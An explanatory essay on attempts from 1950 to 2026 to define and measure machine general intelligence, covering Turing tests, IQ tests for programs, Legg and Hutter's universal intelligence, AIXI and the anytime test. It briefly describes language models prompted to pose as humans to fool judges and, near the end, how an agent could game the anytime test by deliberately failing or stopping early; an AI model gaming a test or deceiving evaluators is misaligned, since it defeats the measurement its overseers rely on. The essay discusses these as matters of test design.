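# Defining and measuring general intelligence, 2007 to 2016: universal intelligence and the search for a test of AGI

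## Why Turing tests and IQ tests do not measure machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, though definitions vary. Researchers have hoped to build one since the 1950s, but for most of that time they have had no agreed way to tell whether they were getting closer. A program that beats the world chess champion is progress at chess, but whether it is also progress towards general intelligence depends on what general intelligence is and how it could be measured in a machine that had no childhood and may not use language.

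Between 2007 and 2016 a small group of researchers tried to define and measure intelligence mathematically. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gave a formal definition of intelligence that applies to any machine. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) then proposed a test that people, animals and programs could all take. Both papers were reactions against the Turing test, which compares a machine with a person in conversation, and the IQ test, which psychologists had spent a century refining on people. Neither test works well for forecasting AGI, which requires a measure that rises as machines approach it, or for recognising AGI, which requires a test that lesser machines cannot pass.

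### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. In the version that became standard, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both trying to appear human, and must say which is which. Typing hides the body but lets the interrogator ask about nearly any subject. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

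Some critics argue that a machine could pass a Turing test without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically and still differ in the processing behind the behaviour, so that one is intelligent and the other is not. His example is a machine that contains only a table, in which programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into the time allowed. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types out its next line. The table would be impossibly large, but it is logically possible. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processes. John Searle had made a related argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), in which a man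 in a room answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols. The room seems to understand Chinese from the outside, even though the man knows none.

Legg and Hutter point out that these arguments apply to any test that looks only at behaviour, and reply that they care only about performance. That is probably good enough for a forecaster. The opposite objection, that an intelligent machine could fail the test, is more serious, and Turing anticipated it. Slow arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a computer, and a machine might likewise think in a way quite unlike a man's. Turing called the objection a very strong one and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105,621. The right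 answer is 105,721. To play well, a machine that adds instantly and correctly has to hide the fact, so the game is a test of humanness.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add two practical complaints about the Turing test. It gives no score, so a developer whose program fails cannot tell how far it fell short or whether it did better than last year's. It also needs a human judge, so the result depends on who is judging.

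*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on Turing's imitation game, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber served as a referee. Ten judges conversed with six programs and two people for about seven minutes each, on one fixed topic per terminal. Five judges took the winning program for a human. Three took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, and at least one of them explained that "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare."

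The winning program's declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so its non sequiturs counted as in character. Shieber calls this trick PARRY's finesse, after an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists reading transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients. The trick reappeared in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. A third of the judges had taken it for human after five-minute conversations, which meets Turing's figure of at most 70 per cent correct identifications. Its makers had given it the character of a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its odd English and patchy knowledge to age and nationality. Over the next two years, several researchers proposed replacements for the test.

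### What language models did to the test

Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, changed the results. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game under controlled conditions with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator held two text conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then judged which was the human. If interrogators cannot tell the difference, they should choose the machine about half the time. Over 1,023 games, they chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included for comparison, in 23 per cent. In a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, they chose GPT-5 in 59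 per cent of its games and LLaMa in 56 per cent.

So machines have passed, by a much stricter standard than the one in Turing's forecast. But the models that passed had been told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When GPT-4.5 was told only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator, with some background facts, its score fell to 36 per cent. Its knowledge and ability to reason were the same under both prompts, and a measure of intelligence should not halve because the subject changes its manner of speaking.

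The results also depended on who was judging. Undergraduates judged LLaMa, when it was playing a character, to be human in 45 per cent of games, and online participants did so in 65 per cent. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games and made small talk far more often. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, so the 1991 judge's rule about Shakespeare, which was wrong at the time, would now work fairly well. Jones and Bergen suggest treating the test as a measure of humanlikeness.

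Other trials disagree about how robust the result is. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. Only one participant misidentified the language model, and they called claims of a pass premature. Time alone does not seem to explain the difference. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit, and their games in Finnish lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, since Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, a sample too small to rule out a fair-sized edge in either direction. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and this strategy did worse than any other.

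If judges look for the wrong things, a pass may reflect their mistakes more than the machine's ability. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They collected written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, paired each human answer with a machine's, and asked people and language models to tell them apart. On their scale, zero means guessing. People scored 1.36 when they had to pick out GPT-4's answer and 1.10 when they had to pick out the human's; with GPT-5's answers, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. GPT-5 as a judge scored above 2 on both tasks. People were missing most of the difference in the text, since a simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92 per cent accuracy.

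Speech, which Turing deliberately excluded, is still harder for machines than text. In the English spoken trials of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged human speakers to be human 86.7 per cent of the time, but no system more than 37.8 per cent of the time. A voice, however, has little to do with intelligence. The whole record is hard for forecasters to use, because Turing test results now reflect a system's medium and persona more clearly than its abilities.

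### Giving the machine an IQ test

IQ tests, which psychologists already used, give a numerical score without relying on a judge's opinion. In people, these scores are stable over time and predict academic performance, among other things. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed making good performance on such tests the goal of AI research, an approach they called Psychometric AI. Their definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, equates intelligence with excelling at every established and validated test that psychologists use on people. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability.

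In 2011, just after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, issued a public challenge. He offered to have his editorial board and other specialists put together a battery of tests that would give Watson an IQ score. The programmers would know the types of question in advance at the lower of the challenge's two levels, but not at the higher one. Only a machine that succeeded without that knowledge "could be said to be truly intelligent". Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the offer soon.

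Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody already had. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe had described a Perl program of about 960 lines, with a list of 25,143 words, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project and took a quarter of a semester. Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that most questions came in a few formats. Their program handled two of them, finding the missing item in a series and finding letters that complete two or more words. For a series, it checked a set of rules. Given 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it would find that each number is one less than double the previous one; given 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, it would find that each is the sum of the previous two plus two. For questions it had no method for, its score included the average result of a random guess.

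The exercise was meant to show that a program nobody thought intelligent could pass IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo grant that Detterman's board could easily write a battery that average people pass and the Perl program fails. Someone would then improve the program, and the board would have to write another battery. Websites go through the same cycle with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must type to prove they are human. A battery chosen because machines fail it distinguishes people from current machines, but has no particular connection with intelligence.

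IQ tests work on people because human abilities are correlated. People who do well at number series also tend to do well at vocabulary, mental arithmetic and spatial puzzles, and psychologists call the common factor behind these results *g*. A twenty-minute puzzle test can therefore indicate how well a person would do on many tasks it doesn't include. But psychologists established these correlations by testing large numbers of people, and they need not hold for programs, because a program that solves number series may be unable to do anything else.

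There is also no obvious way to establish the link for machines. IQ compares a person with a population, but there is no normal population of programs, and any population one picked would change within a few years. Difficulty ratings have the same problem, because psychologists call an item hard if few people get it right, and a programmer can write software that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also consider keeping the human ratings and relying on the items most closely tied to *g*, but that does not work either. Series completion has one of the closest ties to *g* in people, yet a student's program could do it, while reading distorted letters, which people do without thinking, remained difficult for machines for years.

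Researchers nevertheless kept writing programs to solve intelligence test problems. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2016 survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, counted about thirty, from a geometric-analogy solver of the 1960s to Spaun, an artificial brain model with 2.5 million neurons. Half had appeared since 2011. Very few could take more than one kind of test, and many had parts of the solution built in by hand. Rather than rejecting the tests outright, the survey recommends using many different kinds of problem, so that a program cannot succeed just by switching between specialised routines, and constantly adding new items, so that systems cannot memorise the answers. New items are even more important for testing language models, whose training text may well include published test questions.

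### Difficulty without a population: the C-test

If human pass rates cannot say how hard a question is, something else has to. Hernández-Orallo had been working on this since the late 1990s, and the tool he used was Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an object, in this sense, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K_U(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, such as a string of symbols, p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language that runs p. The string 1010101010101010 has low complexity because "print 10 eight times" is a short instruction, and it would still be short if the pattern continued for a million digits. A string with no pattern has high complexity because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string.

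The reference machine matters because an instruction that is short in one language can be long in another. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so a string's complexities on two machines U and V never differ by more than a constant, c(U,V), which depends on the machines and not on the string. This constant is negligible for a very long string, but for a puzzle of ten letters it can be larger than the difference in complexity between an easy item and a hard one.

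Kolmogorov complexity has a worse defect, which is that no procedure can compute it in general. One can try programs in order of length, but some of them run for ever and no general method identifies those, so a shorter program still running might yet print the string. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, gets round this by charging for time as well:

Kt_U(x) = min { l(p) + log time(U, p, x) }

where the time is the number of steps U takes to produce x. Once a search has found some program that prints the string, it has a cost to beat. Any better program must be shorter than that cost and must finish within a fixed number of steps, and that leaves a finite list to check.

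The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo published with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, consists of letter series whose difficulty comes from this calculation. An easy one, of complexity 9, runs a, d, g, j. Each letter is three places after the last, so the next is m. A series of complexity 14 runs c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d. Its moves through the alphabet are back two, forward one, forward two, back two, forward one, stay, forward two, back two, forward one. From the fourth letter on, a cycle of four moves repeats, and the next move is "stay", which gives the official answer, d. (The first round of the cycle lacks its "stay". The C-test is supposed to use only patterns without exceptions, so a second b was probably left out in print.) The higher number means only that this rule takes more instructions to state than "go forward three".

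A complicated enough rule can justify any continuation of a series. The C-test therefore uses only series in which one explanation is clearly simpler than any other, which also makes the answers less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Its items range in complexity from 7 to 14 because its designers found those below 7 trivial and those above 14 too hard.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report a strong correlation between people's results on the C-test and on a standard IQ test, though they add that the procedure was amateurish and that many difficult tasks correlate with IQ. The result is still notable because the C-test's difficulty scale comes from computation, without reference to how people perform.

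The Perl program then solved some C-test problems of high complexity and could score slightly better than people overall. Hernández-Orallo concluded that the test captured at most a part of intelligence. The test defined difficulty mathematically, but a programmer could still build a specialist in that type of question. The test also requires no planning or exploring, because the subject looks at a finished series and names a letter, and nothing the subject does affects what comes next. This is also Legg and Hutter's main criticism. Hernández-Orallo had already sketched a remedy in his early papers, in which the subject would get the exercises one at a time, with a reward or a penalty after each answer.

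## Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's definition and the objections to it

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that covered action as well as the pattern-finding that the C-test measures, so that exploring, planning and learning from mistakes would all affect the score. They started from what psychologists had said about human intelligence and turned it into an equation.

### One sentence from ten definitions

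Legg and Hutter set out ten definitions, beginning with that of Alfred Binet, whose 1905 test was the first modern intelligence test. Binet stressed judgement and adapting to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and Robert Sternberg defined it as skill at attaining whatever one wants in life. All ten definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Profit or success implies a goal, though the definitions leave the goal open, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. They combined these features and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

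Legg and Hutter's informal definition leaves out reasoning, memory and language. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and think a machine might achieve the same effect with capacities that humans lack. The definition also doesn't specify how wide the range of environments should be or which environments matter most. Their equation specifies both, and most of the later objections concern how it does so.

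### From the sentence to the formula

At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. The tester uses rewards instead of instructions because a machine, like a dog, may not understand language. The tester can set a different goal by changing the rule for when rewards arrive.

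In the formal version, the agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment μ is a rule that assigns a probability to each observation and reward, based on the same history. Either can work in any way internally.

Which of two agents has the higher total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Researchers usually handle this by shrinking rewards by a fixed factor with each cycle of delay, but the factor then determines how far ahead an agent should plan. With a factor of 0.95, the horizon is about 20 cycles. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on such a setting, so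 they admitted only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's value in an environment, V(μ,π), is its expected total reward there.

They define the "wide range" as every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. Some critics objected that the real world might not be computable. Legg and Hutter replied that no law of standard physics is known to be uncomputable, and that a computable approximation would still be extremely accurate.

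There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the kth number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is correct and 58 is wrong, so people are rewarded for using the razor. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem, since many hypotheses fit what it has seen. If simple environments count for more, agents that bet on simple hypotheses will do better on average.

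More intelligent agents will not do better every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers you a $10 note twenty times and gives it to you each time you say yes. Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth offer. Saying yes to it is still the intelligent choice, and someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive by luck.

The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity introduced above. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. The whole definition is

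Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π), summed over every μ in E

Here Υ, a capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of agent π. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ on the reference machine, and V(μ,π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The weights sum to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

The weight of each environment depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

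### Which agents score higher

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for no reward. An agent at the top always slides down in the next cycle, for a reward of 2^(−k). An agent that considers only the next reward always rests. If k counts from 1, it receives 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + ..., a total of 1/16. An agent that considers the next two rewards climbs, because climbing and then sliding gives more reward than resting twice. It slides in every even-numbered cycle and receives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., a total of 1/3. A short program can describe this environment, so the difference between the two totals has significant weight in Υ.

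Arguments of this kind rank simple agents. An agent that acts at random comes lowest among those not trying to fail. A basic learner, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, does better than the random agent in almost every environment. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels only at chess and misses even trivial regularities in other environments. Chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter do not say whether Deep Blue scores higher than the random agent. A learner that remembers the last two rounds does better than the basic learner, because it can handle an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions. One that also plans two steps ahead does better still.

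AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible Υ by construction, but no computer can run it. It starts by giving every computable environment μ its weight 2^(−K(μ)) and revises the weights as observations come in. In each cycle it considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter could not place people on the Υ scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. This is a serious gap for recognising AGI, because Υ has a maximum but no known value for human-level intelligence.

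### Objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because no general procedure computes K and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test, and they draw a comparison with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although any practical test can look for only some regularities. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, somebody could have built a patterned sequence that passed. This is a good defence of Υ as a definition, but a forecaster still needs a test. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, adopts Υ and then replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, which requires somebody to choose the tasks and weights.

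Block's look-up table and Searle's Chinese room are objections to Υ as well as to the Turing test. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance in any well-defined situation, Υ already measures it, and if it never does, its absence has no practical importance. A later theorem makes the look-up table objection harder to dismiss. It shows that when later rewards shrink towards zero, an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by following a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period, whatever it does afterwards.

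A table of that size would be extremely inefficient, and some researchers think the definition of intelligence should include efficiency. In 1995 Pei Wang defined intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, which would exclude AIXI because its resources are unlimited. Legg and Hutter argue that requiring limited resources is superfluous if the limits are a fact of nature, since every real agent already works under them. If a new kind of computer removed those limits, they think the requirement would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also say we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

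Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defined two measures, one for each view. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is like Υ but lets the tester choose how much weight to give each goal and each environment. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts this score for the computing resources used. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead divides a measure of what a system can do by the size of its description, so a giant table scores close to zero. Such ratios are less useful for forecasting because a weak system that needs few resources and a strong one that needs many can have the same ratio. Legg and Hutter's proposal to measure intelligence first and resource use separately avoids this problem.

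Another objection draws on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that every optimisation method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind. The objection is that no agent can therefore be intelligent in general. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, while their definition uses unequal ones. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version of the theorem for agents. He considered finite environments that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets exactly the same score, because its past experience doesn't help it predict the future. Any difference in measured intelligence therefore depends on weights that favour some environments over others.

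The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, think that Occam's razor cannot justify the greater weight Legg and Hutter give to simpler environments. They call "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They note that Υ is one case of Bayesian decision theory, which averages results using subjective probabilities. Decision theorists also have criteria that need no probabilities, such as judging an action by its worst possible outcome or by how far it could fall short of the best available action.

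Neither would help here. Some computable environment pays nothing whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst outcome is zero. For any agent there is also an environment that pays only for a long password the agent is very unlikely to type, so every agent can fall almost as far short as possible. A measure that covers all computable environments needs weights of some kind. Dominitz and Manski are right, though, that the razor does not establish these particular weights. Hibbard even suggested that longer programs deserve more weight, since environments are the questions in the test and not the answers. (With infinitely many environments, he conceded, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.)

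### The reference machine

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to say what counts as simple, and that depends on the reference machine.

In a made-up example with two environments, agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the first environment has weight 1/2 and the second 1/4, A's total is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 and B's is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. On another machine, the second environment might have the shorter program, which would swap the weights. The same scores would then give A a total of 0.225 + 0.10 = 0.325 and B a total of 0.075 + 0.40 = 0.475. A one-bit change in the length of each environment's program is enough to reverse the ranking.

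Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, even though it can multiply or divide each environment's weight by no more than a fixed factor. They suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can let a single environment dominate the measure. For any environment, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and runs every other program only if a long string of zeros comes first. That environment then has weight 1/2, and the combined weight of all the others can be made as small as one likes. If the environment is chess, Υ is roughly half an agent's skill at chess, and Deep Blue is rated as one of the most intelligent agents possible. Hibbard recommended defining environments in an ordinary numerical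 programming language, which would give more weight to worlds like ours.

Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved much more in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They constructed a machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. An AIXI built on this machine sticks to the policy unless the policy's prospects are already very poor. It never learns that departures go unpunished in its actual environment, because it would have to risk one to find out. This construction can make AIXI copy almost any computable policy that keeps earning some reward. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets only a third of them right, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than random guessing.

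Three results about Υ follow:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when the test uses another.
- For any given AIXI, some test machine gives it a score near 0 while the best possible score is near 1. All this takes is a heavily weighted environment that pays nothing for ever after AIXI's first action and the maximum after any other.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

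Leike and Hutter call the intelligence score "entirely subjective". The usual reassurance about Kolmogorov complexity fails here because it concerns prediction. A predictor recovers from a bad starting assumption after a limited number of extra mistakes, but an agent may never take the action that would correct its assumption.

None of the repairs proposed so far gives Υ a reference machine that isn't an arbitrary choice. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. One could require that the reference machine and a standard machine each need only a short program to simulate the other, but someone must first choose the standard machine. Adding exploration to AIXI helps the agent but doesn't change the measure, and it forces the agent to try things it expects to be disastrous.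 *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) replaces the weighted sum with another method of comparing agents, which is even harder to compute.

In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, researchers normally avoid the problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. That does not work for ranking agents, because for any two agents that at some point act differently, Leike and Hutter's methods yield one machine that ranks the first higher and another that ranks the second higher. No ranking of the two therefore holds for every machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer to the search for natural machines, but this is only a necessary condition on any suitable class of machines.

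Choosing a reference machine therefore means choosing which tasks matter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here. A measure of AGI needs to give more weight to the tasks people handle, which Υ does not do.

### A version that runs

The proofs show that some machines give absurd results, but not whether an ordinary machine would. Legg and Veness (2011) had already tried an ordinary machine in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoided calculating K by sampling programs at random. If you choose each bit of a program at random, a particular program of length l turns up with probability 2^(−l), so short programs appear more often, in roughly the proportion that Υ requires. An agent's average reward over a large sample of these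 programs therefore estimates its universal intelligence. Legg and Veness called this estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine, a programming language with only eight symbols, which are instructions for moving along a tape and changing what is on it. In each cycle the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, or that had no instruction to read or none to write. They ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

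They tested six kinds of agent, generally on 10,000 sampled programs, though on fewer for the slowest. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
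4. Q(λ), which passes credit for a reward further back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI.

They had expected this order. In shorter trials the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, no longer ranked first. Letting MC-AIXI simulate more possible futures before each action consistently raised its score.

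The order also stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, the layout of the output or the time limit. But these were all small changes to one language, and they describe their result as a single data point. It suggests that a simple machine, chosen without tuning, can rank simple learning algorithms sensibly. It provides much less evidence about testing people. Legg and Veness looked through the sampled environments and found the very short programs dull, but once the programs reached about 30 symbols, they could not understand many of the environments.

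## The anytime intelligence test and its trial on people and programs

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out that universal intelligence, Υ, is a definition and not yet a test. They wanted what they called an anytime test, which would work on a person, an ape, a robot or a program, whether dull or brilliant, and whether it takes a microsecond or an hour to act. The examiner would be able to stop at any moment and still have a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

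Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought the obvious way to build a test of universal intelligence would produce a poor one. That approach takes a random sample of environments, limits the time spent in each, and replaces Kolmogorov complexity with something computable.

### Why a sample of environments is not enough

If a tester drew environments at random using Legg and Hutter's weights, an environment with a one-bit program would come up half the time, and the sixteen or so environments with programs of up to four bits would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. An agent that solved every environment with a program under 20 bits and none above would get almost full marks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubted that such an agent is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

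Hibbard had suggested leaving out the simplest environments, but that would leave weak agents with nothing they could do, and complex environments take longer to explore. A complex environment can also turn out to be easy, because the hard part may lie behind one particular sequence of n actions. With two actions to choose from at each step, an agent acting at random will find that sequence on average only once in 2^n attempts.

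Many environments are also useless for comparing agents. For example, an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does has a very short program on many reference machines, so it gets a large weight.

Legg and Hutter's definition also sets no limits on time. The agent interacts with each environment forever, and an environment may take hours to respond to a single action. The agent may also take years over each move without lowering its score, which makes intelligence look easier to build than it is.

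### Repairing the environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe keep only environments in which the agent can always affect its future rewards. They call an environment reward-sensitive if, whatever the agent has done so far, there are two action sequences of the same length, at most n steps, that lead to different total rewards. The agent can still make permanent mistakes, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as its actions on the other side still affect its rewards. Draughts fails because in some positions every move loses, but the tester can fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

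Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment at 1. Under a cap, most of the reward usually comes early, which favours hasty agents, and the average reward per step shrinks towards zero as the test goes on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dropped the cap, let each reward range from −1 to 1, and scored the agent by its average reward. They also required environments to be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random averages 0. A negative reward need not be a punishment. An ape, for example, could get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for a reward above 1/3.

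In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells, each with its own button. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, the black ball's −1, and the empty cell's 0. Four arrangements are equally likely:

| Cells, left to right | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
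| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **−1/4** | **−1/4** |

A robot that presses buttons at random earns an average of (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4)/3 = 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that always presses button 1 earns 1/2 without looking at the balls, while one that looks and presses the white ball's button earns 1.

For complexity they adapted Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. An environment never finishes running, so they counted the longest time it takes to respond to any one action:

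Kt^max(μ, n) = min { l(p) + log(longest response time of p in the first n steps) }

Here p is any program that produces the environment μ, and l(p) is its length. A slow environment therefore counts as complex, and a subject meets it late in the test, if at all. The limit of n steps keeps the measure computable.

### How the test runs

A tester still has to decide how many environments to use and how long to spend in each. A clever subject needs a few hard environments and plenty of time, while a dull one needs many easy ones. Psychologists choose a test to suit the person's age, but an examiner who knows nothing about the subject cannot do that, and scores from different tests would not be comparable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore made the test adjust itself, by the same rule for everyone:

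1. Set the complexity level, ξ, to 1 and the time slot to one microsecond.
2. Pick a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the subject has not met before, with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the subject act until the time slot runs out, and record its average reward, r.
4. Change the level to ξ + ξr/2. A reward of 0.5 at level 4 leads to level 5, and a reward of −0.5 leads to level 3.
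5. Make the time slot half as long again.
6. Go back to step 2, unless time is up. The score is the average of all the rewards recorded in step 3.

The slots start so short because the subject might be a very fast program. The slot passes one second only after 35 rounds, which together last less than three seconds. A person earns nothing in those rounds, and the zeros count towards the average. A twenty-minute test has about 50 rounds, so someone who needs a second to act could not average much more than 0.3, even with perfect play in every later round. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters more the shorter the test is. They also give a version that counts steps instead of time, and suggest using both versions to distinguish a slow but intelligent agent from a dull one. Anyone comparing people with machines would need the version that counts steps.

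Scoring an agent by its average reward creates a loophole, since the agent could act at random until its average happened to be positive and then do nothing. To close this loophole, the test counts only part of the record of an agent that stops early. If the agent's last action came halfway through the time slot, only the first half of its rewards count.

The proportional rule in step 4 limits what an agent can gain by failing on purpose. If any negative reward sent the agent back to an easier level, it could score nearly 1 in an easy environment, then −0.01 in the next one, and repeat this for an average of about 0.5 without facing anything hard. Under the actual rule, a reward of −0.01 barely changes the level. An agent that scores 1 at level 4 moves up to level 6 and needs a reward of −2/3 to get back to level 4, so its average over the two is 1/6. That average is still positive, but the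 agent will run out of easy environments because the test never repeats one.

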